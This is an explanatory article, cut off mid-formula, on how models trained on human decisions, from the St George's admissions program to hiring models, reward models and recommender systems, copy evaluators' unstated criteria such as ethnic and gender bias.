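# When models trained on human decisions learn evaluators' unstated criteria

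## How a trained model copies a criterion nobody stated

Many machine-learning models learn from records of human decisions, such as which applicants a panel shortlisted, which videos people clicked, or which of two chatbot answers a paid rater preferred. Developers adjust such a model until its outputs match the recorded decisions as closely as possible. The people who made the decisions usually had stated criteria, but these rarely covered everything that influenced them. A selector may respond to a surname, or a rater to a confident tone, without saying so and sometimes without noticing. These influences also shaped the records, so the model reproduces them along with the stated criteria. Employers, universities, online platforms and AI companies all use such models, and all face the problem of finding out what a model has copied.

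### The screening program at St George's

An early, well-documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a program to take over the first reading of application forms, the stage at which the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants without an interview (IEEE Spectrum, *Untold History of AI*). He studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote rules to imitate them, and in 1979 ran the program alongside the human assessors on the same applicants. He modified it until it closely matched the selection panel. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum reports that the program and the panel agreed 90 to 95 per cent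 of the time, which is not quite the same measure. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and it gave worse scores to women and to people with non-European names. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, asked an administrator who was entering forms to try one application two ways. Collier (2020) recounts in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* that the candidate scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a woman who was not white. Lower scores were better, so the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. Collier was writing more than thirty years later, but his figures fit those of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated after he and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission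 found that a non-European name could add 15 points to a score and being female added 3 on average, which together equal the gap of 18 that Collier reported. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview solely because of their race or sex.

The discrimination came from the panel, and the program's close match with the panel measured only how much their decisions resembled each other. The school's administrators had taken that match as proof that the program could replace the panel. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

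Rough arithmetic shows that agreement with the panel is a poor test here. Suppose the panel would have shut out the same 60 people. A program identical except for the penalty would have interviewed those 60 and left out 60 others, so its decisions would have differed from the panel's in 120 of 2,000 cases, or 6 per cent. Anyone choosing between the two programs by agreement would have picked the discriminatory one. The six-point difference is also small enough to be mistaken for ordinary inconsistency. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, makes the general point that accuracy measured on discriminatory test data is flawed.

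Other checks also failed. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and, according to Collier, saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that when staff later noticed rules that gave weight to name and birthplace, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The school's overall numbers didn't look suspicious either, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

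### Terms and a simple formula

An *evaluator* is a person whose decision, rating or click serves as a training example. In paid labelling, evaluators are usually called "raters" or "annotators". The recorded decision is the *label*, which a model learns to predict. A *stated criterion* is what the evaluator or the institution says the decision should depend on. An *operative criterion* is anything the decisions actually depend on, and an *unstated criterion* is an operative criterion that is not stated. At St George's, the panel members were the evaluators and their gradings were the labels. Academic merit was a stated criterion, while sex and apparent ethnic origin were unstated criteria.

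Suppose that each label y breaks down as follows:

y = a·s + b·u + e

Here s is the applicant's standing on the stated factors, and u is the applicant's standing on the unstated ones. The weights a and b are the ones the evaluators in effect applied, even if they believed they were doing something else. The last term, e, is noise, meaning anything that averages out to zero over many cases, such as fatigue, mood or chance.

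A standard regression fits the rule that minimizes the average squared error in predicting y. Given enough cases, with both s and u as inputs, that rule is a·s + b·u, because no rule can predict e and leaving out b·u makes the predictions worse. Each case in the training data has a single label, which doesn't separate the part that came from merit from the part that came from a surname, so the fitting procedure recovers b the same way it recovers a. Franglen spent several years doing by hand roughly what a modern training run does automatically.

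He had also hoped that a program would remove inconsistencies between assessors, and it did. A program gives the same form the same score every time, so e disappears from the formula. The weight b stays, and it now applies to every applicant, including those who might otherwise have had an assessor who did not share it.

Suppose applicant A scores 70 on the stated criterion and applicant B scores 74. The panel silently takes 6 points off B, so the labels are 70 and 68 and A gets the place. (In the formula, a is 1, b is −6, u is 0 for A and 1 for B, and there is no noise.) A model that reproduces these labels exactly also picks A. A model that used only the stated criterion would pick B, and a test against the panel's records would count that choice as a mistake.

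### Why deleting the feature does not delete the criterion

Withholding u from the model solves the problem only if nothing else in the inputs carries information about u. A feature that carries such information is a *proxy*, as surname and birthplace were at St George's.

Take the same panel, and suppose the model's data omit u but include each applicant's birthplace. The group that the panel marks down includes 90% of applicants born abroad and 10% of those born at home, and the stated score does not help predict who belongs to it. The best available prediction deducts 5.4 points (90% of 6) from everyone born abroad and 0.6 from everyone else. If B was born abroad and A was not, B's predicted score is 68.6 and A's is 69.4, so A still wins. This prediction also introduces a new error, because applicants born abroad who do not belong to the group lose 5.4 points that the panel would never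 have deducted.

Sometimes the stated criterion itself is the proxy. Žliobaitė invents a society in which monthly salary equals 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. She generates ten people by this rule and fits a model that sees education only. It returns 602 plus 128 per year of education. In the notation above, the weight on s has changed from a to

a + b·Cov(s, u) / Var(s)

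where Cov(s, u) measures how far s and u move together and Var(s) how widely s varies. More data will not remove the extra term. It vanishes only if the evaluators gave u no weight, or if s and u are uncorrelated.

In Žliobaitė's ten cases, dropping ethnicity from the model removes most of the discrimination, at least between the groups as wholes, although she concludes that dropping the sensitive feature is likely to amplify it. Immigrants in her data earn 760 less than natives on average. Of that gap, 260 follows from their having fewer years of education, and the other 500 is a penalty for ethnicity. The model without ethnicity predicts a gap of about 333, so it still applies about 73 of the penalty, or 15%, through education. The penalty for having little schooling did grow, for natives as much as for immigrants. The model retains 15% because education accounts for about 15% of the variation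 in ethnicity among these ten people, and in a linear regression of this kind the two shares are equal. Education is a weak proxy for ethnicity here. With much stronger proxies, such as surname and birthplace together, nearly the whole penalty returns.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) considers the extreme case in which two features carry the same information. The paper notes that ridge regression, a method that discourages large weights, can give each feature a weight of 0.5. If one is removed, the other gets a weight of 1. Lasso regression, which pushes some weights to zero, may give either feature a weight of zero. A zero weight on "ethnicity" in a fitted model is therefore poor evidence that ethnicity played no part in the decisions it was trained on.

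Tests on real data support the warning, although deletion sometimes helps and its effect can't be counted on in advance. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment on the Adult data set, a standard collection of census records used to predict income. Removing gender from the inputs barely changed the models' accuracy or the disparity between men and women. The labels in that data set are incomes rather than a panel's verdicts, so the result is evidence about proxies in general, not directly about copied judgment. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested deletion in four policy settings. Deletion somewhat reduced disparities in school crowdfunding and student outcomes but didn't eliminate them in either. It had no effect in housing safety, and it made the models slightly less fair in a project on inmates' mental health.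 Deletion may reduce fairness because a model can use the sensitive feature to make better predictions for the disadvantaged group.

Human selectors use proxies too, which makes it harder to choose what to delete from the training data. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for education and some other predictors, ethnic minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, as one would expect if selectors were reacting to the name on the form. If someone trained a model on those decisions and removed only the column for ethnic origin, the model could still use surnames, the better predictor.

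Checking a model is awkward because measuring b requires a record of u. Žliobaitė therefore argues that developers need sensitive data while building a model, even if the finished model must not use it. The Commission for Racial Equality reached a similar view in 1988 and recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form. Without that question, nobody could compare the proportion of minority students a school admitted with the proportion who had applied.

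### Preference data and reward models

The same mechanism operates in the training of chatbots, though the labels look different. A language model first learns to continue text, and its developers then train it further to give answers that people want. Since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, they collect *preference data*, which are records of which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person chose. From these records they train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, to score responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual way of linking scores to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

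P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the noise term. If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. As the gap between the scores widens, the probability that the higher-scoring response is chosen approaches one. Training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The developers then use the reward model's scores to steer the language model towards high-scoring responses.

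The score takes the place of a·s + b·u. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator is using, which the annotator's instructions need not mention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally accurate answers and choose the more confident one seven times in ten. The formula then adds about 0.85 points for confidence, although the instructions asked only for accuracy. The copied criterion then shapes what another model writes, whereas at St George's it decided who got an interview.

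### Prejudice, habit, setting and expertise

At St George's the unstated criterion was prejudice. Other unstated criteria are unexamined habits. Lowry and Macpherson thought that discrimination in medicine all too often had no explanation beyond historical and cultural tradition. They also acknowledged that it can begin as a bad solution to a real problem. Some overseas doctors lacked the English they needed, and an appointments committee might reject applicants with foreign names as a crude way to screen out poor English. St George's did not have that excuse, because its applicants had all come through the ordinary British application system and would have had a good command of English.

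A reward model fitted to human choices may also pick up effects of the conditions in which people made them. Lambert notes that the visual display of the options influences which one people prefer, and that raters' preferences may shift as they work through many examples in a row.

Some unstated criteria reflect real expertise. An experienced assessor may recognise a promising application, or a programmer a sound piece of code, well before being able to explain why. Developers of language models depend on this ability. According to Lambert, they turned to preference data because much of what people want from an answer is hard to express, while telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A reward model that learned only the criteria in the raters' instructions would miss much of what the developers wanted from the raters' judgements. A nonzero b therefore establishes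 that the evaluators used something they did not state, but not whether it deserved any weight. Determining that takes evidence from outside their decisions, such as how the people they chose later performed.

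## Hiring models and the recruiters they learn from

Employers hold some of this outside evidence because several people handle a job application and each leaves a record. A recruiter reads the résumé and decides whether to offer an interview. Interviewers decide whether to make an offer, the applicant decides whether to accept it, and a manager later judges the work. A developer can use any of these records as the label, and that choice determines whose criteria the model can copy.

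### Interviewed, hired, performed well

In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020, revised 2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman studied a large American company that hires consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about 90% of interviews ended without a hire.

The label "was interviewed" exists for every applicant and records only the recruiter's judgement. A model trained on it imitates the recruiter, as the program at St George's imitated the panel, and nobody can tell from the data that the recruiter was wrong. The label "was hired" adds the judgement of interviewers, who met the candidates and graded their technical skill, communication and cultural fit. It also depends on whether the candidate accepted the offer, and it exists only for people a recruiter chose to interview. "Performed well" is closest to what an employer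 wants, but very few applicants ever get such a label. Of nearly 49,000 people who applied in 2016 and 2017, 296 had a performance rating. The rating may also reflect the manager's own unstated criteria.

According to Li and colleagues, some vendors train their models to predict recruiters' interview decisions. Others train on hiring but record a zero for every applicant who wasn't interviewed, which treats a recruiter's rejection as proof that the applicant would have failed. Li and colleagues instead trained their hiring models only on applicants who were interviewed.

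For comparison, they built a model that imitated the recruiters. Given one applicant whom the recruiters had interviewed and one whom they had not, it ranked the interviewed one higher 77% of the time. The model that predicted hiring was less accurate on the equivalent test, at 64%. Among interviewed applicants, however, the imitation's scores were almost unrelated to who got hired, and applicants with higher scores were slightly less likely to be hired. In the small group with performance records, people with higher scores tended to perform somewhat worse.

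The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones. They should have done better if recruiters were good at removing hopeless applicants. Good screening therefore probably does not explain why the recruiters' preferences predicted so little among the applicants who remained.

### Amazon's experimental tool

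The best-known hiring model is harder to interpret, because public reports don't make clear what label it was trained on. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the work, that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to review résumés and automate the search for talent. The experimental tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that it was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The trade magazine Recruiter, in *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), relayed the explanation that the models had looked for patterns in CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men. Arab News (2018), which carried the Reuters story under its original title, also said that the technology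 returned results "almost at random" and that Amazon shut the project down.

Later accounts are less precise. People Matters, in *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, wrote that the tool "was rejecting women candidates", whereas Reuters described an experimental tool that gave star ratings. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, says the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and disadvantaged candidates from certain women's colleges. Goodman argues that the tool did this because it looked for résumés like those in its training data, and that it would therefore reproduce the existing workforce. But the training data were reportedly CVs from applicants, and most people who apply to a company never work there.

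The phrase "patterns in CVs" describes the model's inputs but not its label, and the explanation for the penalty on "women's" depends on that label. If the label was a recruiter's decision, the model may have copied the penalty from recruiters. If the tool scored résumés by their resemblance to earlier ones, the penalty could have arisen just because few earlier applicants had used the word, even if no recruiter held it against anyone. The near-random results also suggest that chance set many of the weights, although chance is a weaker explanation for two penalties in the same direction. The case is good evidence that a résumé model can penalise signs that an applicant is a woman, but weak evidence that Amazon's recruiters did so.

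### Choosing the likeliest hire or the least familiar one

Li and colleagues knew exactly what their label was and used it to compare two kinds of model. They had 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. They trained both models on the first two years, then had each choose as many interviewees from the later applicants as the recruiters had chosen.

The supervised model simply picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for being unusual:

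score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B is larger when an applicant's features differ from those of people already in the training data, because the model's prediction is less certain for them. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and a B of 0.02, while a less typical applicant has 17% and 0.05. Their scores are about 0.24 and 0.27, so the less typical applicant gets the interview. The result goes into the training data, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks. If these applicants do badly at interview, the model stops choosing them.

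| Who chose the interviewees | Hired, as a share of those interviewed | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The two models' hiring rates are estimates, because most of the applicants they picked were never interviewed. The researchers estimated the missing results from those of interviewed applicants with similar records. This is reliable only if recruiters weren't using relevant information missing from the data. They probably had little such information, because they never met the applicants and saw résumés in a standardised form. A separate comparison of borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter, also favoured both models.

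The supervised model more than tripled the estimated hiring rate and cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. It can't have copied this drop directly from the recruiters' preferences, because it was trained to predict interview outcomes. Applicants turning down offers don't explain the drop either, because the share fell below 2% when the researchers trained the model on offers instead of hires. The interviewers may have been biased, too few Black and Hispanic applicants may have been interviewed for the model to learn from, or the model may have picked up real differences in what the company was looking for. The exploring model's results suggest that scarce data played a part, because it selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews and still had an estimated hiring rate well above the recruiters'.

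All of these rates are based on the company's own standard. If its interviewers held an unstated criterion, both models learned to satisfy it, and a higher hiring rate would partly measure how well they satisfied it. The authors acknowledge this and claim only that the models improve decisions as judged by the company's revealed preferences.

They also tested the exploring model without access to race, ethnicity or gender. The Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so a model with access to this information treated Asian applicants as familiar and gave them smaller bonuses. Removing the information removed that disadvantage, an effect that would be hard to predict from the usual argument about proxies.

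### How inconsistent recruiters can produce a less biased model

Inconsistent recruiters accidentally let in some of the unfamiliar applicants that an exploring model would seek out. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) works out when such accidents are enough to make a model trained on biased decisions less biased than the people who made them. The result is the main counterexample to the view that imitation always copies bias.

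In Cowgill's model, a recruiter can interview only one of two applicants, here called the insider and the outsider. The outsider would pass the interview with probability p₁ and the insider with a lower probability p₀, but the recruiter prefers insiders. Mood, weather or some other irrelevant influence occasionally changes the choice, so the recruiter picks the outsider with probability q, which is at most one half. An engineer later receives a file showing which applicants got an offer, with a zero for anyone who failed the interview or never had one.

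The rate of offers in the file is q·p₁ for outsiders and (1 − q)·p₀ for insiders. An algorithm that always picks the type with the higher rate will choose outsiders if

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose outsiders pass 60% of interviews and insiders 30%. The threshold is then one third. If the recruiter picks outsiders 40% of the time, the file shows offers for 24% of outsiders and 18% of insiders, and the algorithm picks the outsider every time. If the recruiter picks them 25% of the time, the rates are 15% and 22.5%, and the algorithm never picks an outsider. Even a slightly inconsistent biased recruiter therefore does less harm to outsiders than the algorithm trained on that recruiter's record.

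Noise helps here, but in the formula y = a·s + b·u + e it averaged out and left the penalty b, because the two cases use different labels. At St George's the label was the panel's own verdict. Cowgill's label includes an interview result that the recruiter did not decide, so noise helps by getting some outsiders into the interview, where they can pass. Cowgill's argument does not apply to a model trained on "was interviewed", because that label is the recruiter's choice alone, and the algorithm would compare q with 1 − q and pick the insider whenever the recruiter usually did.

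Even with a suitable label, the result needs several conditions:

- The recruiter must be inconsistent enough, and how much is enough depends on how much better the outsiders are. If they passed 40% of interviews instead of 60%, the threshold would rise from 33% to 43%. Large mistakes are therefore easier to correct than small ones.
- The inconsistency must be random. If recruiters admitted outsiders only after spotting some exceptional quality that the file omits, the algorithm would overrate the rest.
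- The interviewers must be reasonably fair. In the example with pass rates of 60% and 30%, if outsiders' successes counted for half their value or less, no amount of noise in the recruiter's choices would make the algorithm prefer them.
- There must be enough data for the algorithm to estimate the rates accurately.

Meeting them usually reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When q is 40%, outsiders look a third more likely to pass than insiders in the file, but they are actually twice as likely. The record would be accurate only if the recruiter chose at random.

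An engineer who also knows who got an interview can remove the threshold by using only interviewed applicants, whose pass rates are p₁ and p₀. This works if the recruiter's lapses are random and the file contains enough interviewed outsiders. It is the advantage of Li and colleagues' decision to leave out everyone without an interview.

Cowgill's analysis also strengthens the case against choosing a model by its agreement with past decisions. An algorithm reduces bias only in noisy settings, where it fits those decisions poorly. A developer who rejects every model with a poor fit will therefore reject the ones most likely to improve on the recruiters.

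### Cowgill's field experiment

Cowgill then tested an algorithm at a large company that wanted more qualified software engineers than its screeners were finding. The algorithm learned from four years of applications to predict which applicants would receive an offer. The company used it to score about 40,000 new applicants and flagged roughly 800 whose predicted chance of an offer was at least 10%. A computer randomly assigned half of them to an automatic interview and the other half to the human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

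The screeners chose about half of the flagged candidates they saw. Automatic interviews added another 30% whom the screeners would have rejected, and most of the rest had withdrawn. The extra candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass, and 18% more likely to accept an offer, than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners favoured. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are a crude measure of productivity, although the company reviewed each contribution for quality. The algorithm also led the company to hire more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without referrals or previous experience.

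The coin flip makes this strong evidence that the algorithm chose better than the screeners at one company, for one kind of job. The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Cowgill writes that the largest gains came from applicants whom screeners usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But in the March 2020 draft, the section on the role of noise has a heading and no text. Consistency alone could have brought some improvement, since an algorithm's judgment doesn't vary from day to day, but it would not explain why the gains came from the kinds of applicants screeners tended to reject.

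Li and colleagues' supervised model and Cowgill's algorithm both learned from interview results, but Li's model reduced the selection of Black and Hispanic applicants while Cowgill's increased the hiring of racial minorities. Knowing the training label rules out some explanations, but it does not predict who will gain. The model's weights do not predict this either, because an algorithm may give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants if the screeners it replaces penalised inexperience more. In Cowgill's experiment, the weights and the effects often had opposite signs. To find out whom a model helps, an auditor has to compare its choices with those of the people it replaced.

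### Disparities that vanish in the average

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of a hiring model in use. It analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, or about 2,400 applications per position. To narrow these down, the employers used the vendor pymetrics, whose applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database, so no recruiter supplied the training labels. Pymetrics then recommended applicants who played like the employees.

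The researchers applied the American "four-fifths rule", which flags a selection process when one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed the test for them.

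Pooling results across jobs can hide failures of the rule. In an invented example, a model recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants for a finance job, and 80 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for a warehouse job. Both jobs fail the rule, in opposite directions, yet the pooled rate is 55% for each group. In the real data, only 4 of 877 positions failed for White applicants, so positions with small gaps probably did more to hide the failures than opposite gaps did. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers had used pooled figures and found no cause for concern. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, because American guidelines define discrimination job by job.

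The study shows a disparity but doesn't identify its source. Recruiters' criteria could have entered the models indirectly, because past hiring determined who the current employees were, and each employer chose which of them to use as examples. Groups might also play the games differently for reasons unrelated to the job, or differ in traits that matter to it. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models worked, and only 40% of applicants had reported their race. A name-swapping audit would not settle the question, because the games don't contain names. In their summary for Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers go too far in saying that the tools "increase racial bias", because they never compared the recommendations with what recruiters would have decided about the same applicants.

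A single vendor can also apply the same criterion at different employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected by chance if the decisions were independent.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a California federal court, job applicants allege that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Workday denies making the hiring decisions and has asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group, with a hearing due on 9 March 2027.

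## Recommender systems trained on clicks and other quick choices

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or products that a website shows each visitor. The evaluators are the users, who are often just passing the time and, unlike recruiters, may not realize they are judging anything. The platform's stated goal is to show them what they want to see, and the labels are their clicks, likes, comments and viewing times. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

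Unlike an employer, who can eventually see how a recruit performs, a platform rarely learns whether someone was glad to have watched a video, so it treats watching as evidence that they were. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that such a system predicts clicks, while its designers hope to identify preferences, and that people can click mindlessly.

### A model of biased clicks

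Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, apply this idea to prejudice. Psychologists have found that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, and people may not endorse the prejudice when they stop to think. A system trained on quick choices should therefore copy more of it than a system trained on slow choices. The paper expresses this in a formula:

P(click) = logit⁻¹(u(1 − b·g))

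Here u is how much the user wants the item, and g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise. The bias b is larger when people choose fast. The function logit⁻¹ is the curve that reward models use to turn a gap between scores into a probability. If u is 2, the user clicks on an own-group item 88% of the time. If b is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for fast ones, the user clicks on an equally wanted out-group item 86% of the time when choosing slowly and 77% when choosing fast.

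The formula works as intended only when u is positive. When u is negative, multiplying it by (1 − b) brings it closer to zero and makes a click on out-group content more likely. This matters because people click on far fewer than half the things they see, and any click rate below 50% implies a negative u. Subtracting a penalty from u, instead of shrinking it, would express the same idea without this problem.

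Agan and colleagues also argue that a system can magnify the bias in the clicks. Nobody has seen a new post yet, so the system can't rank it by its actual click rate. It uses a prediction, which is in effect the average click rate of earlier posts with the same recorded features. Suppose own-group posts have a click rate one percentage point higher on average. Recorded features, such as topic and length, make click rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and everything unrecorded adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. (These are the values in the paper's simulation, read as standard deviations.) If the system could rank posts by their actual click rates, a random own-group post would rank above a random out-group post about 55% of the time. When it ranks them by predicted click rates, this rises to about 76%. The average gap is still one point, but averaging has removed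 most of the other differences between posts, so the gap determines the order of many more pairs.

Averaging clicks across many users also spreads bias, because the habits of the biased ones lower the ranking of out-group posts for everyone.

### Choosing films in a hurry

To test the effect of speed, Agan and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose four films from a list of 42 and promised them a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender. The researchers used names that suggested a race and gender and assigned them at random, so the names carried no information about the films. They told half the subjects that they had five minutes, which was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. A recommender counted as own-group if the name matched the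 subject's race or gender.

The researchers then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for subjects whose choices they had left out of the training data.

| Experiment | Condition | Extra chance of choosing an own-group recommendation | Own-group advantage in the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 981 people, racially mixed | Unrushed | 1.4 points | about 1 place |
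| 1 | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| 2: 753 white men | Unrushed | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| 2 | Rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

The first experiment supports the theory, but not strongly. In the paper's regression, rushing increased the preference for own-group recommenders by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0.

The second experiment is harder to interpret. Rushing did not increase the bias in the men's choices, yet the model trained on rushed choices was more biased than the model trained on unrushed ones. *Automating Automaticity* concludes that a model can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That is possible because averaging removes noise, but a model can also magnify a chance pattern in the sample. The researchers trained only one model per condition, and the reported margins of error seem to reflect differences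 among the films and subjects it ranked, not how much the model would have changed if trained on different subjects' choices. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two larger experiments with 1,600 white men each, one with a one-minute limit. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

A third experiment tested the effect of a biased ranking on 757 white men, all of them rushed. When the films appeared in random order, the men had no statistically significant preference for own-group recommenders. When a model trained on the earlier rushed choices set the order, own-group films appeared about eight places higher on average, and the preference grew to about 4 points. The men were choosing from the top of the list, where the model had placed own-group films. If a platform trained its next model on such choices, it would be treating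 part of the effect of its own ranking as users' taste.

### Two Facebook rankings

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook, which at the time ranked friends' posts in its News Feed and potential new friends in a list called People You May Know. Users in a 300-person survey reported deciding more carefully about adding friends than about reacting to posts, so the theory predicts more bias in News Feed than in People You May Know.

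In 2020 the researchers held video calls with 662 American users, who shared their screens and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feeds. The users rated each post from a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while an assistant recorded the poster's apparent race. 436 of the users also went through 60 suggested friends. Among posts that users rated equally, those from people of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher in the feed (standard error 0.21). A post rated one standard deviation higher appeared 1.69 places higher, so sharing the user's race counted for about as much as a rating 0.7 standard deviations higher.

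The users' ratings showed no such preference, with 25.1% of own-group posts and 24.9% of out-group posts rated in the top quarter. In People You May Know, own-group suggestions appeared 0.24 places lower, a difference well within the margin of error.

The researchers repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, defining groups by religion, mainly Hindu and Muslim. Posts from users' own group appeared 1.11 places higher in News Feed (standard error 0.40), but weren't detectably more likely to be among the first ten. The audit again detected no bias in People You May Know, but the sample was too small to rule out an own-group advantage of 0.84 places.

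The News Feed result is fairly solid as a measurement, but the explanation for it is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see how either algorithm worked, and that the two differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate quick choices as the cause. Users also answered different questions for the two algorithms. For suggested friends, they rated how familiar the person was, not how much they wanted to add them. The American result for People You May Know also depends on the sample, which was young, mostly female and disproportionately Asian. When the researchers reweighted it to match the national population, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as News Feed's.

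Closeness is another possible explanation. If people are closer to friends of their own race, and Facebook promotes posts from close friends, own-group posts will rank higher even without biased clicks. In one wave of interviews, the researchers asked about family ties and found that own-group posts from people outside the family still ranked 1.16 places higher. This check does not account for close friends.

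### Are stated wishes polite fictions?

All of this assumes that the ratings reflect what people want. A sceptic could say that clicks show people's preferences more accurately, because people may inflate their ratings to be polite. A white user who isn't interested in a Black friend's posts may give them a 5 while a researcher is watching and scroll past them when alone. In that case, News Feed has learned the user's real preference, and relying on quick choices hasn't distorted it.

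Agan and colleagues reply that the users did not know the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 users to guess its purpose, none mentioned race or bias. To hide a preference deliberately, users would have had to track their ratings for each group across 60 posts. The researchers also argue that politeness should have affected the answers about suggested friends, where they found no bias.

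The first reply is the strongest. The second rules out careful deception, but a user could add a point out of habit without keeping a tally. The third is weak because the question about suggested friends concerned familiarity, and people have little reason to be polite about whether they recognise a name. The film experiment offers better evidence, because nobody rated anything in it and the two conditions differed only in time pressure. If subjects had only been acting on a settled preference for their own group, more time pressure should not have strengthened that preference, but in the first experiment it did.

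An experiment can show that people choose differently when they are rushed, but not that the slower choice is the true one. Agan and colleagues call deliberate choices "preferences" for convenience and accept that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain.

### When longer visits make users worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a different unstated criterion, the pull of one more item. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest would have preferred the host to take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right. The host can't tell these two cases apart from how much the guest ate.

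In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's interests count as the user's real ones. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
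- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. The authors call this "moreishness".

A visit has two parts. The reflective side enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. It then wants to leave, but the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective side and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives

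items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

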